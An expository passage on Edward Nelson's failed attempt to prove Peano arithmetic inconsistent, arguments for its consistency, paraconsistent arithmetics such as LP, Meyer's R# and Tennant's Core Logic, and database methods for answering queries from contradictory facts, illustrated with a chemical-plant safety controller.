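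For an ordinary theory, step 4 is only hypothetical, because a consistent T does not prove its own consistency. Nelson wanted to find a theory that could prove enough of its own consistency to carry out the step anyway, which would give a real contradiction.

Nelson started from Robinson's arithmetic, Q, which has no induction, and extended it to a theory Q* by considering only numbers with certain additional properties. Any proof in Q* translates back into a proof in Q. Yet Q* is strong enough to describe Q's proofs, and it proves that no proof in Q that avoids quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") reaches a contradiction.

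David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann showed how to convert a proof of a contradiction that uses quantifiers into one that doesn't. The converted proof can be enormously longer, and Q* cannot prove in general that the conversion finishes. Q* can prove this for proofs below fixed limits on two measures of complexity, which Nelson called rank and level. (The rank of a formula is the number of "there is" quantifiers in it.) Nelson believed that every step of the surprise examination argument used only proofs below some such limits. If so, this partial consistency result would be enough for the argument, and the contradiction would affect not only PA but also a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which most logicians consider very safe.

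### The error

Nelson announced his claim on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, with an outline and part of a book. Baez (2011) reported it in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* on 27 September, and less than two hours later passed on an objection from Tao concerning the Chaitin machine.

Suppose that m = 1. Step 2 then gives a proof, of limited rank and level, that some x has complexity greater than L. But the machine stops at the first suitable proof it finds, which may concern a different number y and have much greater rank and level. The machine's run shows that K(y) is at most L, while the proof it found shows that K(y) is greater than L. These bounds conflict, but the partial consistency result covers only proofs of limited rank and level, so Q* cannot rule the conflict out.

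Making the machine accept only proofs below the limits does not fix the argument, because the program must then contain those limits. Nelson's argument has to repeat step 4 more than 2^L times with different limits, and there are too few short programs to describe all of them, so at some stage the limits take more than L bits to write down. The machine is then longer than L bits, and its output y may have complexity greater than L.

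Nelson answered on 28 September that he was working in a single fixed theory. Tao replied that the argument used many restricted versions of that theory, and that a restricted version can take longer to describe than the full theory because the description must also specify the restriction. A value of L that is large enough for the full theory may therefore be too small for a restricted version. On 29 September Tao set out both alternatives, with and without limits on the machine, and neither gave a contradiction.

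Nelson conceded on 1 October. In *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) credited Tao and Tausk with finding an irreparable error and explained that the Chaitin machine might find a shorter proof of high complexity, "with no control over how high". He added that the consistency of PA remained an open problem.

Nelson had also written a proof checker called *qea*, which printed every proof in full so that a mathematician could inspect it without trusting the program. *Here we go again* quotes his report that *qea* had checked 733 axioms, definitions and theorems in 93 seconds. These came from just over 100 pages at the beginning of the book. The faulty step was in the outline of a later part, which Nelson had not yet written in a form that *qea* could read, so the program had never checked it.

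In a comment on the same post, Roy Cook argued that any such proof would be self-defeating, because reasoning about formal proofs requires a theory of strings at least as strong as PRA, which Nelson was trying to prove inconsistent. Another commenter replied that an explicit derivation of a contradiction would not depend on such a theory. That seems right, because anyone could check line by line that the axioms lead to 0 = 1. A proof in PA of the statement "PA is inconsistent" would be much weaker evidence, since PA might be consistent and still prove this false statement. Nelson intended to produce the explicit derivation.

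### The second attempt

By March 2013 Nelson believed he had corrected the mistake. Two of his unfinished manuscripts, *Elements* and *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (Nelson, 2015), appeared in 2015, after his death. The second begins the formal derivation. The logician Sam Buss and Tao wrote an afterword to both.

Buss and Tao found that the new version treated Chaitin machines differently and avoided the earlier problem. But it still had to refute the possible values of a count one after another, and they could make only the first refutation work. For the later ones, the machine's program needs the number of the stage the argument has reached, and that number may take too many bits to include. The only alternative they could think of was for the machine to find a certain proof and then wait until enough short programs had finished. This seemed to require the theory to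 assume its own consistency, so the argument ran into Gödel's theorem again. They allowed that Nelson might have had something else in mind. They did not expect anyone to complete the project, but thought its techniques might help distinguish the strengths of weak theories of arithmetic.

### Reasons to believe that PA is consistent

The simplest argument that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent is that the natural numbers, its standard model, satisfy all its axioms, and nothing can satisfy a contradiction. This assumes that every formula of arithmetic is definitely true or false of the natural numbers, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in it. Voevodsky pointed out that some of these formulas express uncomputable properties. If PA proved both P and not-P, we might have no way to calculate which was wrong.

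Gentzen's proof does not assume that every formula is definitely true or false. In Chow's account, it treats a statement as a position in a game, which a player wins by reaching a true statement about particular numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The player chooses the number for "there is an x" and can come back later to try another, while an opponent chooses the number for "for every x". Gentzen showed how to turn any PA proof into a winning strategy for its conclusion. No strategy wins for 0 = 1, because it is false and leaves nothing to choose, so PA does not prove it.

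The difficult part is showing that the game always ends. For this, Gentzen needs his principle that a computed sequence of nested lists that never increases must eventually stop changing.

Chow justifies the principle by induction on how deeply the lists are nested. Lists are in dictionary order, and the items within each list run from largest to smallest. If a sequence of lists never increases, then neither do their first items. Those items have one less layer of nesting, so by induction they eventually stop changing. Next the number of copies of that item stops changing, then the item after those copies, and so on. Each new item is smaller than the one before, so by the same induction this process must end. PA can prove the principle for lists nested to any fixed depth, but not for all depths at once.

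One can object that the argument provides no general way to compute when a sequence will settle. Chow replies that rejecting it for that reason would also mean giving up the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which students meet early in a course on analysis and which says that every bounded infinite sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. RCA₀, a theory that roughly covers computable mathematics, proves neither this theorem nor the consistency of PA. Friedman showed that a version of the theorem for fractions, together with a weak base theory, is consistent only if PA is.

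Mathematicians have also used PA for a long time without finding a contradiction. Lipton (2011), in *What If Peano Is Inconsistent?*, observes that RSA encryption relies on Fermat's little theorem millions of times a day, and that someone would probably have noticed a failure. He would still believe the theorem even if PA were inconsistent. One of his readers added that any contradiction should be easier to find in stronger theories such as ZFC, and people have searched those theories without finding one.

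This evidence is stronger for some parts of PA than for others. Encryption tests one theorem with a simple proof, and ordinary mathematics rarely uses induction on a formula with, say, ten alternations of quantifiers. Experience with a system counts for less if nobody has looked hard for a contradiction, as nobody had with Frege's axioms before Russell. Nelson did look hard, and his failure to find one is some evidence that PA is consistent.

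A message to the mailing list titled *Voevodsky* argues that one can coherently doubt every proof that PA is consistent, although its author does not doubt them. One can doubt Gentzen's principle, or that we understand induction over uncomputable properties. Chow thinks such doubts do not make the question open, because the consistency of PA is a theorem by the usual standards of mathematics. He imagines a strict formalist who regards mathematical symbols as meaningless. This person has no conclusive reason to think that a computer search for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b² will fail, even though the proof that it must fail is more than two thousand years old.

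The two sides disagree more about what to call an open problem than about how likely a contradiction is. One mathematician, commenting on *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* (2011), estimated the probability of consistency at about 0.995 for PA and 0.99 for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The commenter became slightly more confident in PA after Nelson's proof failed, but thought his methods might be more likely to produce a contradiction in set theory. These figures are one person's impressions, whereas some later algorithms compute probabilities for unproved statements.

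### What would survive if PA failed

Proofs are finite, so a proof of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many of its induction axioms. Logicians divide PA into fragments according to the formulas on which they allow induction. The fragment IΣ₁ allows induction on formulas of the form "there is an x such that ...", where any further quantifiers range only up to a stated bound. IΣ₂ also allows "there is an x such that for every y ...", and each later fragment allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Any contradiction in PA would therefore be provable in some fragment IΣₙ.

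Fragments with more induction can prove that faster-growing functions always have a value.

| Theory | Induction | Proves that this always has a value | Does not prove this, if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded arithmetic (IΔ₀) | Only formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded | x² | 2 to the power x |
| Elementary arithmetic | The same, with an axiom that 2 to the power x always exists | Towers of 2s of any fixed height | A tower of x 2s |
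| IΣ₁ | One unbounded "there is" | Every primitive recursive function, including a tower of x 2s | Ackermann's function, which grows faster than all of these |
| IΣ₂ | Two alternating quantifiers | Ackermann's function | Some functions that IΣ₃ can handle |
| PA | All formulas | Every function that some IΣₙ can handle | The length of Goodstein's sequences |

If someone found a contradiction in IΣ₅, all the higher fragments would be inconsistent too, along with PA and ZFC. The discovery would not show whether IΣ₄ was consistent. If it was, everything it proved of the form "every number passes this check" would still be true. Goodstein's theorem would lose its usual proof, but IΣ₂ would still prove that Ackermann's function has a value for every input.

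PA proves that each fragment is consistent. For any given limit on the complexity of formulas, it can define truth for the formulas below the limit and show that proofs using only those formulas never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove this for all limits at once unless it is inconsistent. IΣ₅ is enough to prove that IΣ₄ is consistent. But if someone found a contradiction in IΣ₅, that proof would give no reason to trust IΣ₄, because an inconsistent IΣ₅ would prove IΣ₄ consistent whether or not it was. Anyone who wanted to fall back on IΣ₄ would need another reason to trust it, such as Gentzen's principle for less deeply nested lists.

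If Nelson's claim had been correct, much less of arithmetic would have remained usable. PRA and IΣ₁ prove the same universal arithmetical statements, so a contradiction in part of PRA would make IΣ₁ and all the higher fragments inconsistent. Buss and Tao suggest that his 2013 argument needed either IΣ₁ or bounded arithmetic with an axiom for superexponentiation, so elementary arithmetic, which can prove a good deal of ordinary number theory, might still have been consistent. Bounded arithmetic is weaker still, and is close to the theory in which Nelson hoped to rebuild mathematics. It is consistent if Q is, because any contradiction in it would translate into one in Q.

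The plant controller could still do useful work with bounded arithmetic. Engineers often prove safety by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that keeps the pressure below the limit. If the invariant is simple, the proof needs induction only along the steps of a recorded run, and the record bounds all the quantifiers. Such a proof would still be valid even if Nelson had been right, but the controller would have to discard any proof that relied on a superexponential bound. Unless it had recorded which induction axioms each proof used, it would have to recheck every proof to find out which to keep.

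## Arithmetic in logics where a contradiction does not prove everything

If Peano arithmetic (PA) turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians would have to either give up some of its axioms or keep them and replace classical logic with one in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Logicians have built several versions of arithmetic in the second way since the 1970s. These systems limit what a contradiction can prove, but they lose either some of PA's theorems or some of the ordinary ways of combining proofs.

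### The Logic of Paradox

The philosopher Graham Priest holds that some contradictions are true, such as the one that follows from "this sentence is false". His Logic of Paradox (LP) therefore has three truth values: true, false and both.

| P | Q | not-P | P and Q | P or Q | not-P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
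| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is true, or both true and false, whenever all its premises are. Suppose P is both and Q is only false. Then not-P is also both, so Q does not follow from P and not-P, and explosion fails. "P or Q" is both as well, so disjunctive syllogism, the step from "P or Q" and not-P to Q, also fails.

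Losing disjunctive syllogism is serious because modus ponens, the step from P and "if P, then Q" to Q, is lost with it. Classical logic treats "if P, then Q" as "not-P or Q" (the material conditional), which makes modus ponens a form of disjunctive syllogism, so it fails for the same truth values. Some versions of LP include a symbol for implication, but *Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) notes that it satisfies neither modus ponens nor modus tollens. Ordinary proof by contradiction also fails. *This is not a carrot* (McKubre-Jordens, 2011) explains that one can still reject an assumption that leads to every statement, but not one that merely leads to a contradiction.

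LP does keep every classical tautology. If a formula is false under some assignment that uses the value both, it stays false when we change each "both" to "true", so a formula that is never false classically is never false in LP. What LP lacks is the means to apply these laws. A plant controller that reasoned in LP could accept "the relief valve is open" and "if the relief valve is open, the pressure stays below the limit", and still be unable to conclude that the pressure stays below the limit. (One proposed self-modifying AI agent reasons in LP, and a four-valued relative, designed for computers with contradictory data, adds a value for "no information".)

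### Curry's paradox

One could add a stronger conditional that permits modus ponens, but Curry's paradox limits how strong it can be. Curry's 1942 argument, about a statement C equivalent to "if C, then Q", uses the assumption C twice. Contraction, the principle that lets us count the two uses as one, takes us from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B".

If the axioms let someone build C for any Q, a logic with modus ponens and contraction can therefore prove every statement without using explosion. *Relevant First-Order Logic LP# and Curry's Paradox resolution* (2008) reports that this happens in set theories where every condition determines a set, even when they use the relevant logics E and R. Ross Brady avoided this by removing contraction and some other principles from R. Peano's axioms do not include the principle that every condition determines a set, so arithmetic can keep contraction.

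### Meyer's relevant arithmetic

In the 1970s Robert Meyer proposed R# ("R sharp"), an arithmetic that combines Peano's axioms with the relevant logic R. Relevant logics require some connection between the two sides of an implication. R has the familiar "and", "or" and "not", and a separate implication that allows modus ponens. R's rules do not include disjunctive syllogism.

*Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic* (Ferguson and Priest, 2021) quotes Meyer's example of the difference. The material conditional "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 1" is true simply because 0 = 2 is false. But treating 0 and 2 as the same number gives no reason to treat 0 and 1 as the same. In arithmetic modulo 2, which looks only at remainders after division by 2, 0 equals 2 but does not equal 1.

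In R#, we can determine exactly which equations follow from a false one. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) states that a = b implies c = d if and only if the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. Suppose someone adds the axiom 7 = 12 by mistake. R# already proves that 7 ≠ 12, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. It proves 0 = 5 and 3 = 18, but not 0 = 1 or 2 + 2 = 7. In PA, the same mistake would make every statement provable. The worst mistake in R# is to add an equation like 0 = 1, which implies every other equation because 1 divides every number.

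Without contraction, the error spreads less far, because a = b then implies only equations whose two sides differ by the same amount as a and b. But such a theory can no longer prove that x = y implies xz = yz.

### Why R# does not prove 0 = 1

Meyer showed that R# is not trivial by giving a model with only two numbers. *Alien Intruders in Relevant Arithmetic* (Meyer and Mortensen 2021), first circulated as a technical report in 1987, describes the model in detail.

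1. The only numbers are 0 and 1. The successor of 0 is 1, and the successor of 1 is 0.
2. The equations 0 = 0 and 1 = 1 have the value both. The equations 0 = 1 and 1 = 0 are false.
3. "And", "or" and "not" follow the tables for LP. To evaluate "A implies B", rank the values from true down through both to false. The implication is false if A ranks above B, both if A and B each have the value both, and true otherwise.
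4. "For every x, A(x)" has the same value as "A(0) and A(1)".
5. None of Peano's axioms is false in this model. The axiom that 0 is not a successor looks like the exception, because 0 is the successor of 1. But 0 = 0 has the value both, so its negation does too, and the axiom as a whole comes out as both. Induction holds because a property that belongs to 0, and passes from each number to its successor, belongs to 0 and 1, and there are no other numbers.
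6. The rules never lead from acceptable statements to a false one. For modus ponens, if A is true or both and B is false, then "A implies B" is false.
7. So no theorem of R# is false in the model. Since 0 = 1 is false, R# does not prove it.

The model does not rule out a proof of 0 = 2, because 2 and 0 are the same number in it. Mortensen (2021), in *A Remark on Relevant Arithmetic*, recalls that around 1980 he thought this was an error in Meyer's claim that R# proves no false equation. After several days he realised that one can change the modulus. For example, R# does not prove 3 + 6 = 4 × 4, because the two sides, 9 and 16, are different numbers modulo 17.

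### What Gödel's second theorem still rules out

The argument needs little more than truth tables and can be carried out in R# itself. Meyer announced in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, a typescript from the 1970s, that he had repealed Gödel's second theorem, but he called this a philosophical correction and did not claim that Gödel had made a technical mistake.

Meyer listed seven things that "arithmetic is consistent" might mean. The weakest is that some formula is unprovable. The next three are that particular kinds of false equation are unprovable, beginning with 0 = 1. The fifth is that 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable, the sixth is that no formula is provable along with its negation, and the last is that every theorem is true. Explosion makes the first six equivalent in PA, so by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove any of them about itself. In R# they are different properties, and the finite models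 establish only the first four. The models cannot show that R# is free of contradictions, because 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0 are both acceptable in them. Meyer (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, an abstract from 1976, accepts that R# can no more prove this about itself than PA can, and he repeats the point in the later *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##*.

So if R# is inconsistent, its equations are still reliable, but its other theorems may not be. R# defines "x is less than y" as "adding some successor to x gives y". In the finite models, the numbers run in a cycle, so this is acceptable for any x and y. The models therefore do not rule out a proof that 900 is less than 400. The controller could trust R# to add up flow rates, but the models would not guarantee a theorem that the pressure stays below the limit.

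### Theorems that R# cannot prove

Meyer hoped that R# would prove everything that PA does. This would follow if, whenever "A or B" and not-A were both theorems of R#, B was a theorem too. This rule, called γ (gamma), holds for the theorems of R, even though R does not allow disjunctive syllogism on arbitrary premises. Meyer knew that no elementary proof could show that γ holds for R#, because such a proof, combined with the finite models, would give an elementary proof that PA is consistent.

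Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, proved that γ fails for R#. Their example is a theorem of PA about remainders of squares. For every odd number n, there is a number y such that y − z² shares no factor with n, whatever z is. For n = 15, y = 2 works. Written with x in place of n, the theorem is that for every x there is a y such that, for every z, there are a and b with

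a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1.

This theorem can be written without negation, and if R# proves a negation-free statement, it can do so without the axiom that 0 is not a successor. The complex numbers satisfy all the other axioms, including induction. Any property definable by adding and multiplying complex numbers holds either for finitely many of them or for all but finitely many. If it holds for 0 and for the successor of every number it holds for, then it holds for infinitely many numbers and can have only finitely many exceptions. But an exception c would make c − 1, c − 2 and so on exceptions too, so there are none. When x = −1/2 and z is a square root of y, the left side is 0, so the theorem is false for complex numbers and R# cannot prove it.

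This damaged the programme, because Meyer thought that a logic for arithmetic should fit what number theorists already do. Ferguson and Priest are less sure how much it should count against R#. According to Slaney, PA proves an ordinary arithmetical statement A exactly when R# proves "A or 0 ≠ 0". So a reasoner that used R# could still have all of PA's theorems, with "or 0 ≠ 0" added to those that R# does not prove outright, and could treat those more cautiously.

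Meyer also studied a stronger theory, R##, which adds the rule that if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all theorems, then so is "for every x, A(x)". R## includes all of PA and still has the finite models, but no program can check a proof with infinitely many premises. Friedman and Meyer asked whether some theory between R# and R## has the missing theorems and proofs that a program can check.

Slaney arrived at a candidate theory by considering fractions. Since 4/6 equals 2/3, we would expect that if 4/6 = 1 then 2/3 = 1. In whole numbers this says that 4 = 6 implies 2 = 3, which R# does not prove, because it fails modulo 2. Slaney's theory adds the axiom that if 0 is a successor, then 0 = 1. This regains every theorem of PA, but it also makes any false equation imply all the others, so adding 7 = 12 as an axiom by mistake would make every equation provable. The only finite model left has a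 single number, and 0 = 1 is acceptable in it. This model therefore shows that the theory is not trivial, but not that the theory proves no false equations.

Some trade-off of this kind was to be expected, because if elementary methods could show both that a theory includes PA and that it never proves 0 = 1, they would prove PA consistent. Logicians are still trying other conditionals. In *Connexive arithmetic formulated relevantly*, Cano-Jorge and Estrada-Gonzalez (2025) build new arithmetics on finite models like Meyer's, using a conditional from connexive logic, in which no statement implies its own negation.

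### Priest's inconsistent models

In Meyer's models every number belongs to the cycle. In two papers called *Inconsistent Models of Arithmetic* (1997 and 2000), Priest studied models for LP in which small numbers can stay outside it. One such model keeps the numbers below a million as they are and merges all the others into one. The equation 1,000,000 = 1,000,001 is then both true and false, while 2 + 2 = 5 is simply false. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic is acceptable in this model, but so are some falsehoods, such as the claim that there is a largest number. A computer can evaluate any statement in the model, since there are only finitely many numbers to try. Gödel's first theorem does not prevent this, because it applies only to consistent theories. The model does not work for R#, which has an axiom that equal successors imply equal numbers. In the model, 999,999 and the merged number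 have the same successor, but the equation between them is simply false.

### Tennant's Core Logic

Neil Tennant's Core Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism and instead blocks explosion by omitting the Cut rule. In ordinary logic, Cut joins a proof of A from some premises with a proof of B from A to give a proof of B from those premises. Tennant (2013), in *Relevance Logic and Tennant*, explains that Core Logic proves "P or Q" from P, and proves Q from "P or Q" and not-P, but cannot join these into a proof of Q from P and not-P.

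Instead, Tennant proves that two proofs can be combined mechanically. Given a proof of A from premises X, and a proof of B from A and further premises Y, the procedure returns either a proof of B from some of X and Y, or a proof that some of X and Y contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the second outcome cannot occur, so no theorem is lost. Tennant's *Core Logic* (2017) uses this result to claim that the system is adequate for all mathematical and scientific reasoning. Tennant's *On the Adequacy of a Substructural Logic for Mathematics and Science* (2022) defends a similar claim for the classical version against Timothy Williamson.

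This procedure looks very useful for a proof gate because it can turn a worthless safety proof into an explicit contradiction in the axioms, but the gate has to run it. Suppose the gate stores "P or Q" as an established lemma and later combines it with not-P. Each proof is correct in Core Logic, so the gate accepts Q, whatever Q is. To prevent this, the gate must merge the proofs back to the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be enormously longer. Tennant encourages mathematicians to keep using lemmas and to formalise only the steps between them. That is sensible advice for people who trust their axioms, but it would give a gate little protection against inconsistent ones.

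In *Explosion and Cut Required* (2022), Harvey Friedman disputes Tennant's claim about mathematics. He argues that formalising proofs as mathematicians write them requires both explosion and Cut as immediately usable rules. For instance, the usual proof that the empty set is a subset of every set supposes that the empty set has a member and derives a contradiction. Core Logic does have a rule for this case, which lets one infer "if A, then B" for any B when A contradicts the other premises.

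Joseph Vidal-Rosset has a different objection, which concerns the way that rule lets Core Logic prove "if A, then B" from not-A. B then follows from "if A, then B" and A, so unrestricted Cut would bring explosion back, as Vidal-Rosset (2022) points out in another message, *Explosion and Cut Required*. He argues that Tennant has no good reason to restrict Cut. Tennant (2021) had already answered, in *There is no inconsistency either in or about Core Logic*, that the system contains no Cut rule of any kind, only a theorem about combining proofs.

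In June 2026, *A Proof in Coq that Core Logic is not Paraconsistent* (Vidal-Rosset, 2026) brought the dispute to proof assistants with an argument that both Coq and Lean 4 have checked. The formal theorem derives a contradiction from two hypotheses. The first is that explosion is unprovable in Core Logic. The second is a principle about unprovability borrowed from minimal logic, a weak logic without explosion. The principle is roughly that if B does not follow from A, then B does not follow from "(A implies B) implies B" either. But the same formalisation proves the first hypothesis for the fragment of Core Logic it covers, and refutes the second. That fragment is therefore paraconsistent by the usual definition.

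Vidal-Rosset replies that Tennant is committed to the second hypothesis anyway, because he claims that Core Logic rejects explosion just as minimal logic does. Perhaps he is, but that is a question about Tennant's philosophy that a proof in Coq or Lean can't settle, so the paper's title overstates what the theorem proves.

### Classical recapture

Most supporters of paraconsistent logic still want to reason classically, including by disjunctive syllogism, where there are no contradictions. They call this classical recapture. Priest's version treats consistency as the default by considering only interpretations with as few contradictions as the premises allow. It lets us infer Q from "P or Q" and not-P, but we must withdraw Q if P turns out to be provable as well.

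Another approach is to mark the statements that are not both true and false. Ciuni and Carrara's *Normality Operators and Classical Collapse* adds an operator to LP for this purpose. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P", is valid when P is marked.

Both approaches depend on knowing where the contradictions are. With consistency as the default, the controller might infer that a setting is safe, change the valve, and only later find the proof of P. It could then withdraw that conclusion, but it might be too late to close the valve. To be sure in advance, it would have to know that no proof of P exists, and no general algorithm can determine this. With marks, someone has to decide which statements get them. If P is marked and the axioms prove both P and not-P, every statement follows, as in classical logic.

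Recapture is therefore most useful when people already have a good idea of where contradictions may arise, for example in sentences that refer to their own truth, or in a database field with two conflicting entries. No such place is known in PA. Someone with Nelson's doubts might use classical logic for statements whose quantifiers are all bounded, and LP for the rest, but would then lose modus ponens in exactly the proofs that need more induction.

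### Repairing a contradiction or living with it

A classical logician can object that a contradiction shows something in the theory is wrong, so the right response is to find the bad axiom and remove it. Frege's successors did this, and the repaired theory can use all of classical logic. A logic that lets people keep using the inconsistent theory may only delay the repair.

But people can tolerate a contradiction for now and still repair it later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an inconsistency in a theory as worth repairing or studying further, and calls only a trivial theory "disastrously wrong". Repairs also take time, and the first attempt may fail, as Frege's did. McKubre-Jordens gives the example of early calculus, which treated the same quantity as non-zero at one stage of a calculation and as zero at a later one. Mathematicians still drew useful conclusions from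 it.

This seems right only as a case for keeping a theory in use while people watch it.

 

An unattended gate needs more than a change of logic, because the bare gate never searches for a proof that a setting is dangerous. The designer has to make it search for one as well, and refuse the setting if it finds one. With classical logic, a contradiction would then make the gate refuse every setting for which it found a proof of danger, which could be all of them. With a paraconsistent logic, it could keep using the settings that the contradiction does not affect. But the search has to stop at some point, and the gate would miss a contradiction with a longer derivation.

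## Databases and knowledge bases that answer from contradictory facts

Large databases often contain contradictions because operators make mistakes and sources disagree. Programs can find and remove some of these contradictions, but no general algorithm finds them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends a logic in which hidden contradictions cannot produce spurious answers. Computer scientists and logicians have built several systems with this aim since the 1970s.

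A small knowledge base (a store of facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them) is enough to show how the systems differ. The example below describes two tanks in a chemical plant.

- Fact 1: valve 1 is open (from a sensor).
- Fact 2: valve 1 is not open (from the maintenance log).
- Fact 3: valve 2 is open.
- Fact 4: pump 1 is running slowly.
- Fact 5: pump 2 is running slowly.
- Rule 1: if valve 1 is open and pump 1 is running slowly, tank 1 is within its pressure limit.
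- Rule 2: if valve 2 is open and pump 2 is running slowly, tank 2 is within its pressure limit.

The two queries are whether tank 1 is within its limit and whether tank 2 is. Only the first involves the conflict, but a classical reasoner can prove both "yes" and "no" for either tank.

### Belnap's four values

In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using several sources. For each statement, the computer records whether any source has asserted it and whether any has denied it. As *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) explains, this gives four values: told only true, told only false, told both and told neither. In the example, "valve 1 is open" has the value told both, the other three facts have the value told only true, and the statements about the tanks start with the value told neither.

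"A and B" counts as told true if both A and B are told true, and as told false if either is told false. So the condition of rule 1 has the value both. If nobody had recorded the speed of pump 1, the condition would be simply false, because the denial in the log would make it told false and, without a report of the speed, it would not be told true. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves this and other properties of the table in Lean.

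The rules are harder to handle. If we read rule 2 as "either its condition fails or tank 2 is within its limit", Belnap's logic gives no answer for either tank because, like three-valued LP, it lacks modus ponens for such conditionals. Tank 2 is affected even though no source has denied that valve 2 is open, because the logic always allows that this statement might be false as well as true. TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem provers, calls a logic with no conditional "Not very useful!"

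A designer can instead treat each rule as an instruction to mark its conclusion as told true whenever its condition is marked as told true. The system then marks both tanks as within their limits. The conflict over valve 1 still can't produce conclusions about unrelated matters, because each instruction adds only the conclusion written in it. But the answer for tank 1 no longer shows that it relies on a disputed reading.

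Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner that uses a logic related to Belnap's and has a large language model as one of its sources. They asked the model separately whether it could verify a statement and whether it could refute it. In a demonstration on medication safety, the knowledge base had 228 asserted statements and 712 inferred ones. The reasoner found 92 contradictions, including one involving an inference that opioids are not addictive, and none of them spread to the rest of the knowledge base.

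They also tested the two-sided questioning on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It raised the accuracy score (macro-F1, maximum 1) by an average of 0.062 compared with simply asking whether each answer was true. But it reached a verdict on only about 54% of the pairs and took roughly twice as long. The score excludes pairs without a verdict, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions.

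### Maximal consistent subsets

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor suggested keeping classical logic but applying it only to consistent parts of the data. A subset of the data is a maximal consistent subset if it is consistent but adding any other statement from the data would make it inconsistent. The example has two, one without fact 1 and one without fact 2.

Rescher and Manor accept a conclusion if at least one maximal consistent subset implies it. Under this rule, both tanks are within their limits. "Valve 1 is open" and "valve 1 is not open" also both follow, but their conjunction does not. A proof gate using this rule could always rely on whichever reading permitted the action. A stricter version accepts only what every maximal consistent subset implies, which confirms that tank 2 is within its limits but gives no answer for tank 1.

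Users can get better answers if they know which sources are more reliable. Roos (1992) lets them rank some premises as more reliable than others, and resolves a conflict by removing a least reliable one. If the plant's operators trust the sensors more than the log, the system removes fact 2 and concludes that tank 1 is within its limit.

### Repairs and consistent query answering

Database researchers have developed the stricter version as consistent query answering. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) defines a repair as a consistent database that is as close as possible to the original, and a consistent answer as one that holds in every repair. Suppose the plant keeps its valve readings in a table, with a constraint that each valve has only one position. Valve 1 has two rows, "open" and "closed", and each repair keeps one of them. The answer for tank 2 is again "yes", and tank 1 again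 gets no guarantee.

Thirty conflicts like this would produce more than a billion repairs, but the database can answer without listing them. An ordinary query can check, in one pass through the data, whether some row gives valve 1 as open and no row gives it another position.

Hannula describes a similar shortcut for chains of tables, where each row refers to an entry in the next table. The procedure works backward from the end of the chain. If a row refers to a missing or deleted entry, the procedure deletes that row and every other row in its table with the same key. If any rows remain in the first table, every repair contains a complete chain. The procedure runs in time proportional to the size of the database.

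Other questions are much harder. Jef Wijsen and Paraschos Koutris classified the queries that join several conditions with "and" and use each table at most once. Some can be answered with an ordinary database query, others need slightly more but can still be answered quickly, and the rest are coNP-complete. For these, a repair in which the answer fails is easy to check but may be very hard to find. Even some queries with only two conditions are this hard.

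These results treat the query as fixed. Hannula shows that if the query can vary, the problem is harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete), even when each query, taken separately, could be answered by running an ordinary database query. If the constraints can include rules that require further facts, such as "every open valve has an inspection record", no algorithm can answer every case.

Agreement among all repairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose someone adds a rule that tank 1 is within its limit if valve 1 is closed. Every repair then gives "yes" for tank 1. But the valve might be stuck halfway, which would make both rows wrong.

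### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion. In the assumption-based version that de Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, introduced, each conclusion has a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. If the facts and rules all count as assumptions, the example gives these records:

- Tank 1 is within its limit: {fact 1, fact 4, rule 1}.
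- Tank 2 is within its limit: {fact 3, fact 5, rule 2}.
- Contradiction: {fact 1, fact 2}. The system marks this set as a "nogood" and stops using any set that contains it.

The system's answer for tank 1 is "yes, if you accept fact 1", and accepting fact 1 means rejecting fact 2. If an engineer inspects the valve and finds it closed, the program can remove fact 1 and determine, without repeating any reasoning, that the "yes" for tank 1 has no support left.

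Full labels can become very large. Under DeCoste's (1991) definition, a label must cover every set of assumptions that implies the conclusion, although it can leave out any set that contains a smaller set that also implies it. If a derivation has 20 steps, and each can use either of its own two sensors, the label contains more than a million sets. Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, showed that for almost all Boolean expressions the work of finding labels grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

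A smaller record lists only the assumptions behind the derivation the program found, so it never has more entries than there are assumptions. But a conclusion may then seem to have lost its support even though a different derivation would still work.

### Adaptive logic

Diderik Batens's adaptive logics let a reasoner use classical rules as long as certain statements appear to be consistent. If one of them turns out to be contradictory, the reasoner withdraws any conclusions that assumed it was consistent. Horsten and Welch (2007), in *The Undecidability of Propositional Adaptive Logic*, describe proofs in which every line records the consistency assumptions it depends on.

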